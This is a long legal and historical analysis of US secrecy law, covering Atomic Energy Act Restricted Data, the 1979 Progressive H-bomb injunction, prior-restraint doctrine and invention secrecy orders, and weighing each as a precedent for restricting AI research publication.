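Congress wrote "all data" without saying whose. The Atomic Energy Commission took this to include data from companies, universities and people working at home, but its lawyers knew that the wording was a weak point. In 1947 the attorney general told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work. He suggested adding "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt, but Congress never added it.

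The question became urgent in 1960, when American companies took an interest in gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it. The Commission feared that centrifuges would let people enrich uranium in small plants that were easy to hide. From 1964 it tried to write a regulation for private Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress would have taken a step as drastic as making private research secret without saying so. The New York City Bar Association found the legal support "fragile" and the regulation unconstitutional. The Commission kept redrafting the regulation, then put it aside in 1969.

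In practice, the AEC mostly relied on consent. Companies that wanted its secret data signed contracts or accepted permits that bound them to its rules. Others complied when asked. In March 1950, the magazine *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their centrifuge research at the AEC's request. The government has gone to court only once against a private party that refused to comply, over a 1979 article in *The Progressive* magazine.

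The Department of Energy, which took over the AEC's secrecy powers in 1977, has since moved closer to ordinary classification. Under a 1998 rule, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify private information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first did this in June 2001, for information about a method of separating uranium isotopes with lasers. The department also leaves research on new ways of separating isotopes unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" to produce useful quantities of nuclear material.

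A law on AI research could copy this threshold, since many training methods that look good in small experiments fail at larger scale. Researchers could then publish early results without fear of punishment. But a method may already be widely known by the time anyone has tested it at scale.

### The offences

The Act's main secrecy offences differ in the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. The penalties here are those of the 1954 law, and Congress later removed the death penalty:

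| Section of 42 U.S.C. | Conduct | Required state of mind | Heaviest penalty in 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Disclosing Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Death or life in prison |
| 2274(b) | Disclosing Restricted Data | Reason to believe that it will be used for one of these purposes | 10 years in prison |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Same intent as 2274(a) | Death or life in prison |
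| 2276 | Altering or tampering with Restricted Data | Same intent as 2274(a) | Death or life in prison |
| 2277 | Disclosure by insiders to unauthorised people | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data | $2,500 fine |

Section 2277 is the easiest offence to prove, but it applies to insiders and carries only a fine. An outsider who publishes without hostile intent mainly risks prosecution under section 2274(b), and prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the author had reason to expect harm.

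At congressional hearings in March 1980, officials from the Justice Department and the FBI said they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act. Representative Paul McCloskey, a former prosecutor, agreed. He asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the threat of the law was a better weapon than the law itself, and the lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". McCloskey complained in additional views to the House Committee on Government Operations' report that honest scientists had spent months under threat of prosecution because nobody knew what the law prohibited.

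An unclear law can still deter scientists with careers to protect, but it will do much less to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

### Opening the secrets to industry

By 1953 companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and most of the knowledge they needed was secret. President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the controls. The 1954 Act kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, but let companies see some of the data if they followed the Commission's security rules. From 1955 they could apply for access permits.

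In 1954 Congress also loosened the test for declassification. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Almost any useful fact about reactors might help a foreign weapons project a little, so this test was very hard to pass. The test since 1954 has been whether publication would pose an "undue risk", which lets officials accept a small danger in return for a large benefit. Congress also required officials to review the data continuously, but it dropped a House proposal to end secrecy after three years unless they specifically found that it was still necessary.

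Officials released a great deal of information and later regretted releasing some of it. Quist writes that some of the data helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected, and that India's nuclear test in 1974 increased the concern. The government had long held that it could not make declassified data secret again. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some of this data as "unclassified controlled" information.

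A similar problem arises when data moves between secret categories. Officials had moved some weapons design information from Restricted Data to a less strictly protected category, confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data, and the law did not let them move it back. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for the power to do so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*.

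Officials have a strong reason to delay a release if they cannot reverse it. The three-year limit would have forced them to decide. Even three years would be long for AI methods, which other researchers may rediscover within months.

### What secrecy cost researchers

Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told a congressional committee in 1957 that nobody outside the AEC's declassification division knew for certain what was still secret. Outsiders, he said, dared not publish anything "except what they know to be stale". Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, testified that only a favoured few could follow the current problems of reactor design, so only they could be expected to have new ideas about them. Both witnesses wanted looser rules, and industry did gain access to much of the data.

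In 1956 a panel under Robert McKinney recommended that the Commission take all reactor technology out of Restricted Data, leaving any military uses to ordinary classification, and limit the born-secret principle to weapons. It also wanted the Commission to compile the classified and unclassified information on peaceful uses in a form that was easy to consult, with each part open to those entitled to see it. The Commission's general manager, Kenneth Fields, answered that once the Commission had declassified a subject, new findings on it were free of restriction from the start. This is a sensible way to protect research, as long as scientists know where each subject ends. A list of open subjects would help them, but a detailed list of closed ones would also show rogue actors where to look. An AI agency would face the same problem if it tried to tell researchers which training methods to keep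 secret.

Even careful researchers could end up using secret information. In May 1978 Dimitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a document on a weapon design in the public library at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and wrote a paper about it. The Energy Department classified the paper. A year later he found another weapons document there, and a librarian discovered that officials had declassified it by mistake.

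Secrecy also slowed science inside the government. Quist lists duplicated work, weak peer review and trouble recruiting good scientists, though he does not measure their effects. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that the United States could probably have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe if project scientists had been allowed to share more information. He was by then an open critic of these rules, so his estimate deserves some caution. Still, the government's own Tolman Committee, which advised on declassifying the wartime research, reached a similar judgement that year. It thought close control might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty.

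### Did secrecy or scarce material keep the bomb from terrorists?

Mark and Scher observe that nine states have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group has been widely reported to have one. They suggest that the success of Restricted Data "may be indirect", and offer the Act as a precedent for containing dangerous AI. This record fits their view, but it would look much the same if secrecy had done very little.

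A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are extremely hard to make. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that getting the material had been harder than building the bomb from it. The legal scholar Mary Cheh wrote in a 1980 article, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, that experts agreed information was not the main obstacle. A country also needed skilled scientists, expensive plants and the material itself.

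Some knowledge of bomb design got out despite the Act. According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. Nobody built it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. If a student could get that far, a well-funded terrorist group presumably could have too, but it would still have had no plutonium.

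The two explanations overlap because the Act also restricts knowledge of how to make the material. The AEC worried about centrifuges because a cheap, well-described method of enriching uranium in a small building would have made bomb material easier to produce. Secrecy about production may therefore have done more good than secrecy about bomb designs. There is no way to tell how much, since no comparable country published everything.

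AI has a physical bottleneck in chips, which Mark and Scher compare to fissile material. Training a leading model takes so many chips that a small group would struggle to buy and power them without attracting attention. But the comparison is weak in three ways.

Under the 1946 Act the government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, whereas companies sell AI chips for ordinary business and rent them out by the hour. Better training methods can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, while no bomb design removes the need for uranium or plutonium. Mark and Scher themselves cite research suggesting that AI development may move to less specialised hardware. Each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

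The need for chips may therefore keep a small group from training the most advanced models, but it offers much less protection once the weights are public or stolen. Mark and Scher conclude that, with such low physical barriers, enforcing secrecy will be extremely difficult without a robust classification scheme. Low barriers make each secret more valuable, because someone who learns it can use it sooner, but also harder to keep, because more people have the equipment to discover the same thing. Nuclear secrecy could fail repeatedly without terrorists getting a bomb, but if AI secrecy failed, there would be weaker physical barriers to stop people from using what leaked.

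### When an AI model produces the secret

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already apply to AI. Its definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who or what produces the information, so a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be disclosing Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had published together before, and a language model is well suited to doing that.

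Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models that a company runs on its own computers and open-weight models. A company can filter what its own model tells users, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Filters are very hard to enforce on an open-weight model because users have the whole model. If people could retrieve a bomb design from it, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves, or at least the part that holds the design, might be born secret.

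They also think developers could have trouble denying that they had "reason to believe" in the harm. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to risks it had warned of a year earlier, including nuclear ones. If courts treated such warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to test less or to stop publishing what they found.

Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a developer would be liable for such an output, which seems too strong. Section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a developer who knows that one user in millions might try to do so has a plausible defence. The ruling they rely on came from a single trial judge, who was deciding whether to stop a publication, not whether to send anyone to prison. The 1998 rule also seems to require the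 secretary or deputy secretary of energy to decide personally before a private company's model output becomes Restricted Data.

The Act may be more useful before a model's release than after. The attorney general can ask a court to stop someone who is about to break it, without winning a criminal conviction. For an open-weight model, this could be the last chance to keep a secret from spreading, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. But someone would first have to know that the model contained a secret, and a developer without clearances cannot compare the model's answers with classified designs. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them.

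Federal control could also displace state law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson warn that courts might have struck down the nuclear part anyway, because the Act may give the federal government sole authority over nuclear secrets.

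None of this would let the government restrict a training method unless the method itself revealed nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson also question whether information controls are the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct a bomb design, governments should perhaps concentrate on preventing later steps. For nuclear weapons, the obvious one is obtaining uranium or plutonium.

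## The Progressive case: a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, not to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had no security clearance, and the government did not accuse him of stealing anything. Mark and Scher call this the only case in which a court has directly addressed born-secret research. It is therefore the closest precedent for a court order against an AI researcher's own paper.

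### How Howard Morland worked out the design

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a second and much more powerful reaction. This was public knowledge in the 1970s, but the government kept secret the details of how the first explosion ignites the second. In 1978 The Progressive's editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. They hoped that readers who understood the weapons would argue about them more and perhaps support disarmament.

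Morland, a former Air Force pilot who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent about six months on the article. Kirkus Reviews (1981), in a review of his later book about the affair, lists his sources as encyclopedia articles, college physics textbooks, technical articles, interviews with scientists and government-approved visits to weapons factories. He usually told people who he was and what he was working on. Someone may have let a classified fact slip, but the government never argued that he had seen classified documents.

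On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy received a copy of the article from the magazine, with a letter from Day asking officials to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, as Judge Robert Warren recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). They asked the magazine not to publish, then offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order, and the government sued the next day.

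The magazine did not have to submit the article for government clearance. After hearing from Energy Department officials in 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that nobody could require private citizens to submit such work. If the editors had printed the article without sending it in, a judge would probably have had nothing to stop. An AI researcher who posts a paper online without telling anyone first leaves the government in the same position.

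### The test for stopping publication

In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a free press meant no restraint before publication, and that the government could still punish a writer afterwards. The US Supreme Court now protects writers against most punishments too, but is still especially suspicious of prior restraints. A judge who forbids publication silences the writer before anyone can see what harm the words would do, while a prosecutor has to persuade a jury that a publication broke the law.

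*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) is the leading early case. The Supreme Court struck down an order against a newspaper that had printed allegedly defamatory articles, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes mentioned some exceptions, such as that a government could surely prevent the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. Publishing a sailing date could cause immediate and irreversible harm, because an enemy could send a submarine to sink the ship the same day.

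The other main precedent is the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to stop newspapers from printing the leaked study of the Vietnam War. In a short, unsigned opinion, they said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The test that lawyers quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. He accepted that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

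Mark and Scher attribute this sentence to the unsigned opinion. That overstates its authority, because only Justice Byron White joined Stewart. However, the newspapers would have lost without their two votes, and later judges have treated the sentence as the standard. Justice William Brennan would have set an even stricter standard, requiring proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear holocaust or the loss of a troopship.

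White said that the government had not met its burden of proof, at least in the absence of "express and appropriately limited" authorisation from Congress. A law on AI research could supply this authorisation, but White did not explain how far it would lower the burden.

### Why the judge granted the injunction

In the *Progressive* case the government already had such a law, the Atomic Energy Act. Government lawyers argued that it made no difference if parts of the article were Morland's original work, or if he had drawn together facts that were already public.

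The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent reader could find the information, that the country was not at war, and that the Act forbade people to "communicate" data but did not mention publication. They relied on a 1945 appeal by a man named Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, catalogues and conversations at the World's Fair. The court in that case had ruled that material anyone could lawfully collect was not a defence secret.

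Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb had been censored by the government in 1950, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in Morland's manuscript. But Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopedia article. Warren decided between them based on written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts.

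Many of these statements were secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what was in the statements. An AI researcher fighting a classification decision could easily face the same choice between seeing the evidence and staying free to speak.

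Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country also needs a large industry and many skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized nation develop a bomb faster by avoiding dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, a mistake no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

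The judge reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He concluded that publishing the article was like publishing troop movements in wartime, and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a full trial.

This reasoning may appeal to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, because if the possible harm is large enough, even a small chance of it seems to outweigh a magazine's right to publish. But the same argument applies to almost any research on a sufficiently frightening subject, and it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's word "surely". Warren wrote in his discussion that the article "could" speed up a weapons programme, but in his formal findings that it "will" cause direct, immediate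 and irreparable damage by doing so. A country that saves a year or two on a hydrogen bomb is more dangerous, but the damage is neither certain nor immediate.

Warren also understated how hard the Pentagon Papers case was. He wrote that the government had offered no cogent reason for secrecy in 1971 except possible embarrassment. But Justice White was confident that publication would do "substantial damage to public interests", and still voted for the newspapers.

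The statute is a better reason to distinguish the two cases, although Warren thought he could have granted the injunction without it. He ruled that the Act was not too vague and that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that he never expressly discussed whether information could be born secret, though he seems to have accepted that it could.

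### How publication elsewhere ended the case

Warren expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. He offered both sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, and issued the injunction when the offer failed. The magazine appealed, but the appeals court refused to speed up the hearing. In July the Supreme Court also refused, with two justices dissenting, because the magazine had forfeited any right to a quick decision by delaying its own filings.

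Meanwhile, Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, published an article on thermonuclear weapons after spending a week in public libraries. Knoll told MPR (1979), a public radio broadcaster in Minnesota, that the magazine had known nothing about it beforehand. The court order prevented him from saying whether Manning's article was accurate. The magazine's lawyers also pointed to the weapons document that Dimitri Rotow had found in the Los Alamos library, but Warren ruled in June that its mistaken declassification had not made it public.

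On 27 August Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a bomb design in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. Officials tried to warn every recipient. On 15 September they got a court order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on their list of recipients, printed the letter.

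On 17 September the government dropped both cases. The appeals court had heard the *Progressive* case four days earlier, but it never ruled, because the secret was out and a decision could no longer achieve anything. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

Warren's ruling is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow. It is hard to say what the Supreme Court would have done. Many journalists thought at the time that the government would win, and some urged the magazine to give up before the case set a bad precedent for the press.

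The lawsuit also revealed information. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore in a public statement that Morland had described the basic principles correctly. A government consultant swore that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design used in American weapons. Until then, a foreign scientist could not have known whether to believe Morland, an amateur who had taken five science courses. Four scientists at a government laboratory complained to a senator about these disclosures, and officials classified their letter.

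The same problem could be worse with AI methods. Many promising ones fail at larger scale, so a government that sued to stop a paper would tell rogue actors that the paper's method probably worked.

Officials were more restrained in 2015, when Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, published a history of it. The Energy Department objected to parts of the book but did not try to block it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). A newspaper report of the dispute still made the book an immediate bestseller in its categories.

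### Punishing the author afterwards

If the government instead prosecutes an author after publication, courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to a law that punishes publishing on a particular subject. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little more speech than that interest requires.

This test is still hard to meet, but the harm need not be immediate. Mark and Scher defend licensing of AI models by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), about a group that wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. The case seems even more useful to a government that wants to punish publication, because the ban was a criminal law and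 the group had sued to avoid prosecution under it. But the justices stressed that people could still speak independently about the organisations, and a paper for the whole research community is much further from helping terrorists than a private class for them.

The Supreme Court has also repeatedly protected people who publish truthful information they obtained lawfully. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court overturned the conviction of a newspaper that had accurately reported a confidential inquiry into a judge's conduct. The justices said a court must make "its own inquiry into the imminence and magnitude of the danger". A judge could therefore treat an agency's decision to classify a paper as evidence of danger, but could not simply accept it as proof.

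In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court ruled for a radio host who had played an unknown person's secret recording of a call between two union officials, even though the host had reason to know that the recording was illegal. In this line of cases, the government needs an interest "of the highest order" to punish publication. Preventing mass deaths would surely qualify. But the cases involved news about public affairs, and in *Bartnicki* the justices expressly left open how they would treat trade secrets. A judge might think that a technical method deserves less protection than news. Mark and Scher similarly expect the First Amendment to protect academic research and, perhaps less strongly, commercial research.

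### How a discovery differs from a leak

Unlike a newspaper that prints a leak, a researcher who publishes her own discovery does not rely on a source who broke a promise of secrecy. Her notes also carry no classification marking, so a court might well rule that a law punishing her was too vague to give fair warning.

Her position is weaker in two respects, though. When the government loses a document, judges can ask why it did not guard its own files better before punishing the press. It cannot guard a discovery made in someone else's laboratory, so restricting the researcher may be the only way to keep the discovery secret, which makes it easier to argue that the law is narrowly tailored. The public also has an obvious interest in reading how its government went to war, but Warren saw no plausible reason why people needed technical details to debate nuclear weapons, and a judge could say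 the same about a training method.

Morland's case falls somewhere between a leak and a discovery. He worked out the design by reasoning, but the government had known it for decades, and its experts could compare his article with real weapons. An AI researcher's method may be new to everyone. In that case, the government would have no secret records to compare it with and would have to predict what other people could do with it.

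### Is classification a prior restraint?

Mark and Scher call AI research classification a "classic prior restraint", which they define as a government prohibition on publishing private speech. Their own account of the Pentagon Papers suggests that this is too simple. They observe that the secret markings on the study did not restrain the newspapers, and that the restraint began only when the government asked a court to stop publication. Whether classification is a prior restraint should therefore depend on how the government enforces it:

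| What the law does | How courts would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Punishes publication of certain research, with no advance order | Later punishment, subject to strict scrutiny |
| Lets an agency order a particular researcher not to publish | Prior restraint |
| Requires researchers to submit papers and wait for clearance | Prior restraint through licensing |
| Lets a judge forbid publication | Prior restraint, subject to Stewart's test |

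A threat of prison stops people from publishing, much as a prior restraint does, but the legal difference matters to a researcher. If prosecutors charge her for publishing, she can argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, and go free if she is right. But if she publishes in defiance of a judge's order, the court can usually punish her for contempt even if the order was wrong.

A duty to seek clearance restrains every researcher it covers, including the great majority whose papers are harmless. Courts have allowed some licensing of speech, but only with safeguards. Mark and Scher, discussing licences for AI models, list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. A clearance system for papers would need these safeguards at least as much, because a paper is more clearly speech than a file of model weights is. They might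 still not be enough, since an agency that refused clearance would be forbidding publication and might also have to meet Stewart's test.

Mark and Scher's label fits a scheme that uses agency orders, compulsory review or injunctions, but not a criminal law that applies only after publication. Congress could avoid the strictest test by relying on penalties alone, but the government could then act only once the method was public.

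### Two imagined papers

Suppose a university researcher finds a way to cut the cost of training an AI model by a third. A training run that would have cost $90 million now costs $60 million, or a developer can do 50% more training for the same money. The government asks a judge to block publication of the method.

The government would very probably lose if it tried to block a paper on cheaper training. Someone would still have to obtain the chips and data, train a dangerous model and decide to use it for harm, and most readers would use the savings for ordinary products. The government's best argument would be that Judge Warren treated the faster spread of a weapon as an immediate injury. But he was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew, whereas cheaper training speeds up both good and bad uses.

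A law that punished her after she published would have a somewhat better chance of being upheld, since the government could argue that it has a compelling interest in keeping advanced AI from terrorists. The government would have difficulty showing that the law was narrowly tailored. A ban broad enough to cover her method would also cover a large share of ordinary research on efficiency, and it would do little good if foreign laboratories published similar methods a few months later.

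Suppose a second researcher has a working attack on a cipher that banks and hospitals use. A criminal who reads the paper could run the attack that evening. The harm would be direct and immediate, and some of it would be irreparable, because nobody can make a stolen medical record private again. Publishing this paper is much closer to publishing the sailing date of a troopship, and a judge might well grant an order blocking it.

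The government's case could be weaker if the attack needed a month on a large computer cluster for every message, since few criminals could use it, or if most users had already switched to another cipher, since there would be less to protect. The researcher could also argue that users need to know about the weakness and that hostile governments may have found it already. A judge would probably prefer a limited order, such as one that let the researcher announce that the cipher was weak but made her withhold the method for some months while users replaced it. The government would have a particularly good case for withholding the attack program, since courts have sometimes given working code less protection than a written explanation.

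A permanent ban would be much harder to justify, because once users had replaced the cipher, the main remaining danger would be to old messages that someone had recorded.

### What would count as hard evidence

Mark and Scher expect courts to demand hard evidence. They point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They find no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even one of human extinction.

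This is a fair warning, but the weak point in the *Progressive* case was that experts disagreed about whether the article would help anyone build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody doubted that the bombs were destructive. To restrain an AI paper, an agency would likewise have to prove both that the technology is dangerous and that the paper would help someone build it.

Some evidence from 2026 bears on the first point. In June the White House ordered classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the results could show a judge, in private, what a particular model can break into. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which makes the second imagined paper much less hypothetical. But the companies also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and a researcher's lawyer would quote that statement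 to any judge applying Stewart's test.

None of this shows what a rogue actor could do with a published training method. Officials could test this by giving the manuscript to a team with a modest budget, giving a similar team only what was already public, and seeing whether the first team built a dangerous model much sooner. A large difference would be far better evidence than the competing opinions Warren had to rely on. The experiment might take months, however, and the researcher might publish before it ended. A judge could order a short delay while officials gathered evidence, as Warren did for seventeen days in March 1979, but each extension would be harder to defend if officials still had none.

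## Secrecy orders on private inventors

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. It does not need a judge's approval, and the order can apply to people who have no security clearance and have never taken government money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research. The Act covers every field of technology, so in that respect it is a closer precedent than the Atomic Energy Act.

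A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe it well enough for a skilled person to make it, and an enemy could read that description too. Congress first authorised secrecy orders in 1917, for wartime only, and brought them back in 1940. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime powers and release the applications still secret, so Congress extended the system into peacetime.

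### From application to order

USPTO staff screen every application against lists of sensitive technologies from the defence agencies. The current list is secret. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes a 1971 version that the government later released. It included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The application form does not explain what might count as a threat, so an applicant with a new boat design would have had little reason to expect the military to be interested.

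When an invention seems sensitive, the USPTO lets the defence agencies inspect the application. If an agency head thinks that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency head need only think that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

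Both tests are easier to meet than the one in the executive order on classification, and the Act has no ownership condition that would exclude private research.

While the order lasts, the USPTO neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, and the inventor may not tell anyone about the invention without permission. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. One mainly prevents illegal exports and lets the inventor use the technical data fairly widely. Another requires the inventor to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers the remaining cases.

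An order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times by stating that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders continue without renewal during a war or a national emergency declared by the president. President Harry Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it kept secrecy orders in force without annual review until March 1979.

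An inventor who objects to an order can petition the USPTO, which forwards the petition to the relevant defence agency for a decision. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the secretary could rule. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or allow some disclosure. That is few compared with the more than 6,000 orders in force, but most orders cover work done by or for the government, and the owners of that work have little reason to object.

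### Penalties and compensation

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years, pay a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The USPTO can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses the patent and every claim against the government. Inventors can't avoid an order by applying for a patent abroad, because they need a licence to do so in the first six months after filing in the United States and can lose their American patent rights if they apply without one.

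Withdrawing the application does not lift a secrecy order, because the USPTO holds that the order applies to the subject matter rather than the application. But inventors are notified of an order, and until then they may discuss their work freely, unlike a physicist whose findings are born secret.

Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. They can apply once the USPTO tells them that it would grant the patent without the order. If the agency and the inventor cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

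The right to compensation is hard to use. To prove a loss, inventors need evidence of what their invention would have earned, but the secrecy order forbids them to show the invention to customers. In 1980 defence agencies also argued that an order caused no damage if the government was the only intended buyer and had not used the invention.

### How many orders there are

Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the USPTO's official counts of secrecy orders for each fiscal year, which ends in September. Officials use the term "John Doe" for orders on private inventors whose work had no government support.

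| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives later figures of 6,543 orders in force and, in fiscal 2025, 18 new John Doe orders. It cites no source for them.

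The number of new orders grew almost eightfold in four years, but the increase did not come from orders on private inventions, known as John Doe orders. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and none of the 356 was a John Doe order. The National Security Agency, which would have an obvious reason to worry about AI code-breaking, requested two.

Invention secrecy is still a tiny part of the patent system. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that about 50 of 600,000 applications a year end in a secrecy order. That was right for 2020 but is much too low for 2024, when about one in 1,700 did. The same article quotes a former commissioner as saying that only a few dozen of the office's 10,000 or so employees work on invention secrecy.

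### What the House committee found in 1980

The House Committee on Government Operations examined this system in the same 1980 report that covered nuclear secrecy. It found that Congress had never explained why the country needed invention secrecy in peacetime. The Secretary of Defense was supposed to decide which inventions were dangerous, but he had delegated the task so far down the ranks that his office sent nobody who could testify about it.

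The committee's main complaint was that an order rested on an official's opinion, which nobody outside the agency could review. One of its examples was a paint the Navy developed during the Second World War, which let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed. Previously they had to dock every six months. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time. He thought a patent application for it would still deserve a secrecy order, because an application "is a book which tells the complete story". Years later the Navy patented a newer paint for the same purpose and advertised it to industry, without a secrecy order.

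Orders could also stay in force after the reasons for them had gone. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained in force until February 1975.

David Pelton Moore, an inventor who worked alone, lost a business deal after he received a secrecy order. He had invented a rubber-based explosive, which he also offered to the Navy as a propellant, and by 1955 he had interested the United Mine Workers in financing its production. He applied for a patent, and in March 1956 he received the order, which lasted about a year. It barred him from describing the material to anyone who did not already know about it, and the deal collapsed. Nobody ever told him which agency had asked for the order. The government had meanwhile tested his material, and it took him 19 years to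 find out that the test had gone well.

The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years. The department had denied ten claims and settled eight. Large companies did best. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus yearly licence fees, although much of that was for use of the invention rather than for the secrecy.

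The committee wanted Congress to:

- state a public policy that would justify secrecy orders in peacetime;
- replace the agency head's opinion with a more demonstrable standard of damage to national defence;
- make agency heads request orders personally, or else let someone review and cancel the requests;
- consider letting the commissioner refuse a request;
- strengthen the right to compensation.

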